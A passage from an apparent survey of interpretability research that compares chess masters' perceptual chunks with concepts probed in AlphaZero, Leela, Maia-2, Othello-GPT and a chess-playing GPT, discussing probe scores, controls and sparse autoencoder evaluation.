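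Words can still help a player remember a position. Cooke and colleagues found in 1993 that a general description of a position improved recall more when players received it before seeing the board than after. According to template theory, the early description brings up a template in advance, which leaves the whole viewing time for filling its slots. This makes it unlikely that masters' memory for words is unconnected to their memory for patterns.

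### The dispute over abstraction

In *Questioning Chase and Simon's (1973) 'Perception in Chess'*, Linhares and Freitas (2010) describe chess as a game of abstractions, including pressure, open files and time, and of old strategies that players adapt to new situations. They think researchers should not look for expertise in arrangements of pieces on squares. They argue that chunks must contain semantic information, and they want to replace the idea of pattern recognition with "experience recognition". On this view, two positions look alike to an expert when their pieces play the same roles, even on different squares.

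As evidence, they ask the reader to imagine moving every piece in one position by the same number of squares. Experts had told them that this changed nothing. Lane and Gobet (2011), in *Perception in Chess and Beyond*, tried it. White was winning in the original position, but after a shift down and to the left, the black king had no legal move and the game was a draw by stalemate.

They also give the example of a smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Black has a king on b8, a rook on c8 and pawns on a7 and b7, and White has a queen on f4 and a knight on c7. White moves the knight to a6, giving check with both pieces, and the king must move to a8. White then sacrifices the queen on b8, the rook must capture it, and the knight returns to c7 with checkmate. If the whole pattern is moved away from the corner, the king can escape. According to Lane and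 Gobet, a 1999 experiment found that players who had learned this pattern could not apply it to its mirror image.

These examples refute the claim that shifting a position leaves it essentially the same. They don't show that experts perceive only pieces on squares, and Lane and Gobet don't claim that experts do. Lane and Gobet agree that experts also use similarities of meaning, and they expect templates to account for general themes. They also concede that tying chunks to fixed squares causes a problem in a local case. Someone who has learned that a white pawn on d4 can capture a black knight on e5 should be able to apply this to a pawn on e4 and a knight on f5, but chunks with fixed squares provide no natural way to do so.

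Linhares and Freitas also object that the 1973 timing data can't be used to learn about expert chunks, because the master and the beginner produced the same results. Lane and Gobet reply that the results were the same only for the relations within chunks, and that masters build bigger chunks out of the same simple relations.

There is also evidence that abstract knowledge contributes directly to memory. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* reports that David Lane (not the Lane who wrote with Gobet) and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that experts remember positions so well partly because of their strategic knowledge, and not only because they recognise familiar patterns. One example is the "bad bishop", a bishop on the same colour of square as several of its own side's pawns. Two positions can both contain a bad bishop without sharing any visible arrangement of pieces.

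Experts therefore probably use both kinds of unit, and it matters which they rely on more. The abstractions that Linhares and Freitas list all have names. If these were the main units of expert perception, a list of chess terms would cover much more of it than the research on chunks suggests.

### From chess masters to neural networks

The research on masters suggests an argument about AI models:

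1. Expert perception uses units that the experts' vocabulary omits.
2. A test based on that vocabulary would therefore miss part of what a master represents.
3. Neural networks may resemble masters in this respect, so the same test may miss part of what a network represents.

There is fairly good evidence that expert vocabulary omits small clusters of pieces that masters perceive as units. The estimate of 50,000 chunks is rough, but no chess glossary has anywhere near that many entries. Templates, the largest units, do have names. The name "King's Indian" doesn't tell a beginner where 13 pieces stand, but two masters can use it to refer to the same structure. The omission of a unit from masters' verbal reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people often leave out things they could easily name, such as the legs of the table when they describe a kitchen.

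A test based on the vocabulary would miss these units in practice, even though a unit without a name can still be described. For example, Gobet and Simon's simulation stores a common castled position as pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a king on g1 and a knight on f3. Anyone who knows the names of the squares can write this as a rule for a computer to check, but nobody would think of putting it on a list of chess concepts, along with thousands of similar arrangements.

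Suppose the list contains only the concept "White has castled", which is true of 600 positions out of 1,000, and this exact arrangement occurs in 150 of those 600. A unit that detects the arrangement perfectly would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 score of 0.40 for castling. It would therefore show up in the test as a poor detector of castling, rather than as a perfect detector of the arrangement.

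The concept of a bad bishop presents the reverse problem. A master's knowledge of it may not be contained in any single chunk, so comparing the concept with one chunk at a time could give a low score for every chunk, even though the master understands and uses the concept.

The weakest part of the argument is the comparison between networks and masters. Chase and Simon used chunks to explain how masters get around the narrow limits of human short-term memory. AlphaZero doesn't have those limits, because it receives the whole board at once and never has to rebuild a position after a brief look. The memory limits that lead people to pack pieces into familiar groups therefore give no reason to expect the same groups in a network.

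In Chase and Simon's theory, chunks also suggest moves, both when a player sees a familiar pattern on the real board and when one appears in a position the player imagines while thinking ahead. Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* adds that templates may help players think ahead by letting them store information quickly in long-term memory, search among types of position as well as among moves, and make up for details that fade from the imagined board.

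Quick storage and protection against fading make up for weaknesses in human memory. Searching among types of position, or linking a pattern directly to a good move, could help even a player with a perfect memory. A network that has to choose good moves therefore has some use for recurring patterns, but they don't need to be small or made up of neighbouring pieces. It could equally rely on properties of the whole board that no person could take in at a glance. Chess terms might then fit its units even less well than they fit a master's chunks, but for reasons unrelated to how masters remember positions.

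## AlphaZero probed for the concepts of a chess engine

McGrath and colleagues measured how well chess terms fit AlphaZero's activations. Their study, co-written by Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, came out as a preprint in 2021 and in *PNAS* in 2022. It is the strongest early evidence that a self-taught system shares concepts with people. Researchers had found human concepts in networks before, but those networks had learned from photographs that people had labelled or from text that people had written. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, which is why *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes it as an ideal independent test.

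### A vocabulary written by programmers

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading chess engine. Its programmers wrote the evaluation of a position by hand, as a sum of separate terms. "Material" adds up the values of the pieces, and "imbalance" gives a bonus for certain combinations, such as the bishop pair. "Mobility" depends on how many safe squares the pieces can reach, "space" on how many squares in the centre are secure, and "threats" on attacks against weak points. "King safety" combines the pawn shelter around the king with the attacking chances of the enemy pieces. McGrath and colleagues used these terms and their total, and added 116 functions of their own, including ones for whether the player to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pawn pinned to the king.

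McGrath and colleagues chose this version of Stockfish over newer ones so that their results would be comparable with those in Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's 2019 book about AlphaZero, which had also used it. The choice also defined "king safety" in the study as the output of one formula. That single number has to represent all the castled positions that a master may store as separate chunks.

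McGrath and colleagues took the positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a database of human play. After removing duplicates, they drew 100,000 positions to train the probes for graded concepts and another 30,000 to test them. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarer concepts.

### The sparse probe and its controls

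For a concept c and the activations z of one layer, the probe is the usual weighted sum g(z) = w·z + b. With 16,384 weights and at most 100,000 positions, a probe could fit many accidents of the training data. McGrath and colleagues therefore chose the weights that minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …).

The second part penalises every non-zero weight, so the probe relies on relatively few activations. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For yes-or-no concepts, a function converts the probe's output into a probability.

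For graded concepts the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average and the sums run over the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so that coin-flipping also scores 0.

A high score means little if the probe could have reached it without the trained network. The difference in the number of pawns, for example, is a weighted sum of the input, since it equals the sum of White's pawn grid minus the sum of Black's. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on the input as a control. As a second control, they trained it on the activations of a network with random weights, because even an untrained network mixes the input in thousands of ways, some of which may be useful. If the score is low in both controls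 and high in the trained network, training must have made the concept easier to read. They also tried random labels, which gave a score of zero everywhere.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used a stricter version of the last control on an AlphaZero network for the board game Hex. They randomly shuffled the board's cells, using the same shuffle for every board, and trained a second set of probes on the network's activations for the shuffled boards. They then subtracted the accuracy of these probes from that of the first set.

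### When and where the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at many stages of training, from the untrained network to a million training steps. They plotted each concept's scores as a surface over training time and network depth, which they called a what–when–where plot.

In many of these plots, scores are low at the input and in the untrained network, and they stay low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they climb steeply through the early layers and level off at around layer 10 of 20. For example, at 64,000 steps, McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards. An r² of 0.75 means that the typical error is half what it would be from always guessing the average.

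Other concepts behaved differently:

| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | accuracy rises through the whole network |
| Threats (Stockfish 8) | score rises during training, then falls as AlphaZero becomes stronger |
| Imbalance (Stockfish 8) | readable in early layers, no longer readable in the last |
| Material (Stockfish 8) | harder to predict from later layers after 100,000 training steps |
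| Some concepts about pawns | barely predictable |

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on AlphaZero because DeepMind has not released the network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated it on networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that trains engines in the same way. The networks had nearly the same architecture, and they were tested at 12 stages of training for nine concepts, one of which was a set of random labels. The results were very similar to the original ones, so the overlap with human concepts isn't peculiar to DeepMind's network.

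The jump at 32,000 steps also coincides with a change in how AlphaZero plays. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games of a match against the version from 16,000. Kramnik studied such games before seeing the other results, and thought the weaker version valued pieces only crudely. He thought the next improvement, up to 64,000 steps, was mainly in king safety. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps the network also settled on standard opening moves. This agreement makes it more likely that the probes track something that matters for play, but the evidence isn't fully independent, since Kramnik described the games in the same human terms. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study by Schut and colleagues, makes this objection to all manual study of AlphaZero's games.

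### The positions where the probe was most wrong

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. To see what kind of error the probe makes, McGrath and colleagues predicted Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of the fully trained network. They then looked at the positions with the largest errors, the worst 0.05% of a 30,000-position test set, or about 15 positions.

In 12 of these positions the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's and White is about to take back. A formula that adds up the pieces at this moment puts White a queen behind, although White's next move will make the material level. The probe's prediction was closer to the value after the recapture.

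McGrath and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two engines search. Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange is over, so its formula rarely has to evaluate a position in the middle of one. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through an exchange, and its network then has to evaluate the position sensibly on its own. The network would therefore have to encode a little look-ahead that Stockfish's formula doesn't need.

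If this is right, the probe's worst failures are positions where the activations contain a better judgement than the yardstick does, and they still count as errors in the score. But 12 positions out of 30,000 can't explain most of the missing quarter, and the search hypothesis remains untested.

A study of a different engine suggests that the hypothesis is too narrow. Since version 12, Stockfish has had a small neural network that can replace the handwritten formula. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) examined positions where the network and the formula of Stockfish 14.1 disagreed about which side was clearly better. The network was better at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, even without search. It evaluates positions but doesn't propose moves, so a network can learn such tactics without learning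 to choose moves. Networks may learn to look ahead whenever this helps them evaluate a position, regardless of the search they are paired with.

### What a low score can mean

A low score has at least three possible explanations. The simplest is that the network doesn't compute the concept, which may be true of the pawn concepts that McGrath and colleagues could barely predict.

The network may compute something that serves the same purpose as the engine's concept but gives it different values. McGrath and colleagues discuss this as a problem of subjective concepts. Whether a knight is pinned is a matter of fact, but how safe a king is depends on how much weight one gives to a missing pawn or a nearby rook, and two strong players may disagree. Stockfish's own network is the clearest example. Pálsson and Björnsson found that its activations generally agreed poorly with the handwritten king-safety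 term, even though the network evaluated attacks on the king more accurately than the formula did. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once. They conclude that the network evaluates king safety in a different and more effective way. A table of probe scores would wrongly list the network as weak on king safety.

The network may also hold the information in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Suppose each side has one bishop in an ending, and the concept is whether the bishops move on squares of opposite colours. Let a be 1 if White's bishop is on the light squares and 0 if not, and let b be the same for Black's. The concept is true when a and b differ. A linear probe w₁a + w₂b + k would have to be positive for (1,0) and (0,1), which together require w₁ + w₂ + 2k > 0, and negative for (0,0) and (1,1), which together require w₁ + w₂ + 2k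 < 0. These requirements contradict each other. If a layer contained only a and b, the best linear probe would get three of the four cases right, for a score of 0.5 if all four were equally common. The next layer could still compute the answer exactly.

The sparsity penalty adds a milder form of the same problem, because it discourages the probe from using many activations, and the network may spread a concept thinly over thousands of them. A more powerful probe could avoid both problems, but its success would reveal little about the network, because every concept in this vocabulary can be computed from the piece list.

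### What a high score can mean

A probe can also score well by detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. This is a risk for the Stockfish total because material makes up so much of it. For the handwritten formula of Stockfish 14.1, Pálsson and Björnsson attribute 57% of the variation in the total to material and only 9% to king safety. Those figures come from a later version and other positions, so they don't apply exactly here, but a probe that recovered little besides material could still achieve much of the 0.75 score. This score is therefore weaker evidence of a rich, human-like evaluation than it first appears, and the scores for separate terms such as mobility are more informative.

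None of the controls detects this problem. If training teaches a network to compute a property correlated with the concept, that property, like the concept itself, will be hard to read from the input or from a network with random weights, and random labels won't correlate with it. Detecting the problem requires positions in which the concept and the correlated property differ.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, ran a similar test on a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge. Then they tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces, making memorised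 openings useless. The accuracy of the best of their three kinds of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. Across all six concepts, it fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. But accuracy could also have dropped because the probes had learned to use typical features of standard positions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The network also plays far worse at Chess960, so its activations may be less orderly there for reasons unrelated to these concepts. The probes also kept most of their accuracy, and 72% is well above the 50% that guessing would give if half the test positions contained the concept.

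AlphaZero's probes were never tested this way. All their positions came from human games, where many properties occur together because players habitually follow human openings and plans. A king on g1 usually has a rook nearby and three pawns in front of it, so a probe for one of these facts can rely partly on the others. The data include hardly any of the situations that arise only when AlphaZero plays itself. Although AlphaZero was trained without human games, both the concepts and the test positions came from human chess, so the scores measure agreement on the part of chess that people already play.

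The result is stronger in one respect because the human positions differ from the games AlphaZero learned from, so the network's activations line up with human concepts even on unfamiliar material. Scores on AlphaZero's own games might be higher or lower, and comparing the two sets of scores would show how much the agreement depends on the kind of position.

### From reading a concept to using it

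McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes find correlations, not causes. To get closer to what matters for AlphaZero's decisions, they tried to predict one of the network's outputs, its evaluation v of the position, which lies between −1 and 1. They ignored the activations and used only the human concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b).

The tanh function maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. The fitted weights show which concepts help predict the evaluation at each stage of training.

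When the only concepts were the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights moved towards the values in beginners' books and came close after 128,000 steps. AlphaZero had learned by itself roughly that a rook is worth five pawns. When the concepts were six of Stockfish's terms instead, material and space had detectable weights after 2,000 steps. The weights of king safety, threats and mobility became detectable only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 on, when their probe scores also rose. Imbalance briefly received a small weight that soon fell back to about zero. This fits with the disappearance of imbalance from the last layer, and suggests that the network computes something like it early on but doesn't use it directly in the evaluation.

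The weights rank the concepts against each other but don't measure how much of the evaluation they explain together. Pálsson and Björnsson measured this for Stockfish's network and report that the terms of the handwritten formula explain less than 50% of the variation in the network's evaluations. The contributions of the individual terms in their table add up to about 75%, which doesn't agree with the first figure. By either figure, a weighted sum of the concepts that Stockfish's programmers considered important doesn't explain at least a quarter of the variation, and the network plays much better than the handwritten formula.

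Unlike the AlphaZero probing study, later work on other engines has intervened on the network. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves and takes the player's rating as part of its input. They collected over a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 concepts were about 96% accurate on average, and the average hardly changed with the rating. A threat to a piece is as easy to read from the activations at the lowest rating as at the highest, but the move predicted at the lowest rating does not address it. Probe scores alone would therefore not have shown that the model was about to blunder. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4%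 to 82.8%, so the information needed for a good move was already present in the activations.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, took Stockfish 8's terms and used them without any probes. They fed the activations of each layer in a Leela network straight to the stage that picks moves, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. For each layer they then computed

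Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. The result is the change in concept c that the layer's preferred moves would bring about. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats, while later layers gave more weight to the safety of their own king.

This shift made the network's play worse in some positions. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output replaced it with a quieter one. Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations at a late layer in the direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of one set of such puzzles. On a general set, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger effect than random directions had. A human term can therefore be used to steer a network's play. But Sandmann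 and colleagues found the direction by looking for a change in the activations that would alter the "threats" score of the chosen moves. Its existence doesn't mean the network has a unit for threats as Stockfish defines them, and they expect Leela to encode features that fit none of these terms neatly.

### The later layers

In AlphaZero, most concept scores stop rising around layer 10, about halfway through the network. Each layer adds its output to what it received from the previous one, so information persists unless a later layer overwrites or outweighs it. Scores should therefore level off if the remaining layers do nothing further with these concepts. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers may be selecting a move or computing features that their concepts don't cover. They conclude that their concepts probe only the earlier layers.

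Lomasov and colleagues found that probe accuracy declined instead of levelling off, from up to about 85% in the early layers to only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations, but falling accuracy is weak evidence for that. The same decline would occur if the network, after selecting a move, discarded information it no longer needed, such as who controls the centre.

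Sandmann and colleagues read move preferences from different layers of Leela and had them play each other. The rating was 351 at the input stage, 1,082 with four layers to go, and 2,268 at the output, so more than 60% of the improvement came from the last four of 15 layers. The earlier layers never learned to pick moves directly, which probably makes them look weaker than they are, and Leela's architecture differs from AlphaZero's. Even so, much of such a network's strength seems to come from the later layers, where human concepts are least useful for describing AlphaZero.

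To look at these layers without a vocabulary, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder. A layer's 16,384 activations consist of 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The method approximates them as

Z ≈ ΩF,

where each row of F is a pattern across the 256 numbers and Ω records how strongly each pattern is present on each square. No entry may be negative, so patterns can only add up and never cancel. With 36 patterns, or factors, per layer, researchers can colour the board by the strength of one factor and try to guess what it responds to.

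They recognised several factors this way, but most in the later layers remained unexplained. An unexplained factor may be a machine concept that players have no word for, or it may equally be a mixture of several ordinary concepts. The method uses 36 factors to account for 256 numbers per square, and it is not designed to keep separate concepts apart.

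## An Othello-playing network and the choice between "black" and "mine"

Nobody has established which explanation is right for each of AlphaZero's low scores. For Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, researchers found that linear probes had failed because their labels described the board from the wrong point of view. The probes tested for the colour of the disc on each square, the first concept any player would list. They recovered it poorly, so the network seemed to store the board in a form that no weighted sum could recover.

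### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, one playing black and the other white. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a move can affect squares far from the new disc, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

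Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a GPT-style network to predict the next move in Othello games written as lists of moves such as "C5, C6". Its vocabulary has 60 entries, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The network never receives the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. In the 20 million games of its main training set, both sides chose legal moves at random, so it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones.

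After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on unfamiliar games was only 0.02%.

### Probes for black, white and empty

To predict legal moves this well, the network probably has to compute what is on the board. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Each probe took as input the 512 activations that one of the network's eight layers produces after a move. Some probes were linear, and others were small networks with a hidden layer.

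| Lowest error rate in any layer | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes could have reached their error rate of 20% while recovering almost nothing about colour. About 53% of squares in the data were empty, and these are easy to recognise because a square stays empty until its name appears in the list of moves. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time.

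The non-linear probes had clearly found something the network learned in training. To test whether the network used it, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified one square differently. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

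Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This was a reasonable reading of their results. If correct, it would have been a problem for much of interpretability, because linear probes and sparse autoencoders both look for directions and would have missed the most important thing the network computed.

### Mine, theirs and empty

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes reaching a different answer by looking at single units. Some units were active on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 when Black was to move, and to the opposite colours when White was to move. This behaviour is simpler to describe by whose discs they are than by their colour, since the unit detected an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's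 own disc on E2.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained linear probes on the same network with new labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "theirs" if it was the opponent's.

| Method | Labels | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state for that square and move number | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
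| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The new probes also made it much easier to intervene. To change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction d to the activations of every layer:

h′ = h + αd.

The number α sets the strength of the change. This single addition reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the older, more complicated method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

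Both kinds of intervention worked, even though their probes used different labels. So the first interventions showed that the network used information about the discs, but not that it stored this information as colours.

### One square over two moves

An Othello game begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White replies with C6, which traps the same disc diagonally between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. Neither move affects the black disc on E5.

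| Position | Player to move | Colour of the disc on E5 | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | Black | Mine |
| After Black's C5 | White | Black | Theirs |
| After White's C6 | Black | Black | Mine |

The colour label for E5 stays the same while the relative label changes with every move. On D5, the disc goes from white to black and back to white, but its relative label is "theirs" in all three positions.

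For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs". Let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour c, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t.

If a layer represents m along some direction, a linear probe for "black" would need a positive weight on m when Black is to move and a negative weight when White is. The probe has only one weight for both cases, so the effects of the two halves of the data on that weight roughly cancel out.

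Giving the linear probe t as well doesn't help. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ, which is the same problem as with the bishops on opposite colours. A non-linear probe needs only one more step, because c = |m + t| − 1. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' non-linear probe learned to combine m and t in roughly this way. If so, the probe did part of the computation itself, and its success was little evidence of how the network represented the board.

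Nanda also trained two linear probes on the colour labels, one using positions with Black to move and the other using positions with White to move. Each was almost perfectly accurate, and their directions were nearly the negatives of each other. This matches the formula, since c equals m on Black's turns and −m on White's. The labels "black" and "white" worked well when the two players' turns were kept separate.

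### How far off the vocabulary was

The linear probes' failure was thus a false negative. The network did represent the discs along directions, but relative to the player to move rather than by colour. The human labels were nearly right, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" into a colour.

In hindsight, this makes sense because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour. A network that works with "mine" and "theirs" can therefore use the same computation on every turn, whereas one that works with colours needs separate versions for Black and White. Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

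The answer was much less obvious beforehand. Nanda reports that the researcher Chris Olah had predicted that a linear representation would explain the non-linear probe's success. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had thought the representation really was non-linear.

The repair didn't require a new concept, because Othello players think about their own discs and their opponent's all the time. In Kim's picture, "mine" belongs in the overlap between what humans and machines represent, as "black" would. Many of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues wrote for AlphaZero already referred to the player to move, and sparse features of chess networks also follow the player to move. Othello-GPT is therefore a poor example of a machine concept that people lack, but it does show how easily a familiar concept can look like a missing one.

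Nanda and colleagues add that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which quantity it is taken to represent. They imagine a model of the physical world with a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The unit would represent distance non-linearly, but it would be a linear representation of distance squared, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

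If researchers may change the labels whenever a probe fails, they could end up with labels that already contain what the network was supposed to have computed. In Othello, switching from "black" to "mine" requires knowing only whose turn it is, not which discs have changed colour.

Garg (2026) checks this directly in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg first calculated how well one could predict each square from who had placed a disc there and how long ago, without using the network or working out which discs later changed colour. Garg then trained new probes on Li and colleagues' network for comparison.

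| Labels | Prediction without colour changes | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The simple prediction does about equally well with either set of labels, so the relative labels made the answer easier to read from this network without making the task easier in general. The linear probe for colours did worse than the simple prediction, so its 74.5% is no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. Garg used fewer training positions than the earlier studies, which may be why the non-linear probe for colours fell short of their 98%.

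### Othello networks in 2025 and 2026

The linear result doesn't depend on the size of the original network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found linear representations of the board even in a network with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They looked for a linear map to align one model's activations with another's and found that the aligned features were very similar. This method compares networks with each other, so it doesn't require choosing between "black" and "mine".

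The relative labels also work when the rules change. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on variants of the game, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" recovered the board in every variant. In networks that had learned two sets of rules at once, directions from a probe trained on one game could change the predicted moves in the other almost as well as directions from that game's own probe. But all of these variants treat Black and White alike, so they don't show which labels would fit a game in which the two sides have different powers.

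Other results limit what can be concluded from a score of 99%. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that, from about the middle of the game, the network often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Interventions on the network's representation of the board still worked at that stage, which suggests that the network uses the board alongside some shortcut.

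In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe a more serious problem in a network trained on real championship games. Citing earlier work by Vafa and colleagues, they report that this network can predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another, even though both sequences lead to the same board. They therefore argue that even if board probes are accurate, the network may have memorised patterns in the moves. The network trained on random games did not have this problem.

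The probes treat the board as 192 separate statements, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the 192 directions have anything in common. They built a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three states, and computes the score for a square s and a state k as

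score(s, k) = rₛᵀ B fₖ,

where B is a table of numbers calculated from the activations. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with little more than half as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Nobody had told it which squares were next to each other, yet about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board. That share was clearly lower in two control experiments that didn't use the network's activations.

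The result from Lee and colleagues means that a catalogue of all 192 statements could leave out how they are related, even if every statement had a nearly perfect score. "Mine on E5" and "mine on E6" would be two unconnected entries, although their directions share a common structure. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself stores squares and states separately.

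## Features of chess networks scored against a catalogue

Chess allows a much longer catalogue of human concepts than Othello because it has more kinds of piece and many named tactics. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) compiled such a catalogue in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* to compare ways of training sparse autoencoders. Such comparisons are difficult for ordinary language models because nobody has a list of the features that a good autoencoder should find. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, an informal account of the project, mentions that Anthropic had counted how many chemical elements had features of their own. Even that is hard to measure, because a program that searches text for "lead" can't easily distinguish the metal from the verb, whereas a program can always tell from a chess position whether a knight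 is on f3.

### The network and the catalogue

The network comes from an earlier paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, in which Karvonen (2024) trained a small, eight-layer GPT-style model on 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. The model reads a game as text ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") and predicts the next character. Like Othello-GPT, it never receives the board.

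The network is not a strong player. Its moves are legal 99.6% of the time, but it won only 46% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, which has an Elo rating (the usual measure of playing strength) of roughly 1,300. The players in its training games had an average rating of 1,690. A feature of this network that fits no chess term is therefore unlikely to be a superhuman insight.

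Each entry in the catalogue is a yes-or-no property of the position. There are 768 entries for where the pieces stand, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. Karvonen and colleagues drew the others from their own knowledge of chess and from the AlphaZero probing study. These cover whether the player to move is in check, has both bishops, may still castle, has a fork, or has a piece pinned to the king. They also cover which squares the opponent threatens and which squares the player can move to.

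Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders on the activations after the sixth layer, with dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 features. The features mostly represented pieces as "mine" or "theirs", as in Othello, so the researchers used only activations from just before White's moves, when "mine" always means White.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Coverage takes the best single feature for each property and averages the results:

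coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(f, g),

where G is the set of properties, |G| is their number, the sum runs over every property g in G, and the maximum is over all features f. A feature counts as active when its value exceeds a certain fraction of the highest value it ever reaches. Karvonen and colleagues tried fractions from 0 to 0.9 and kept the best result, which usually came from 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

Board reconstruction uses all the features together:

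1. In a first set of 1,000 games, find every property for which a feature has a precision of at least 0.95. One feature may qualify for several properties or for none.
2. For each position in a second set of 1,000 games, see which features are active, and put on an empty board every piece for which at least one of them qualifies.
3. Compute the F1 score of the rebuilt board against the real one, and average over all positions.

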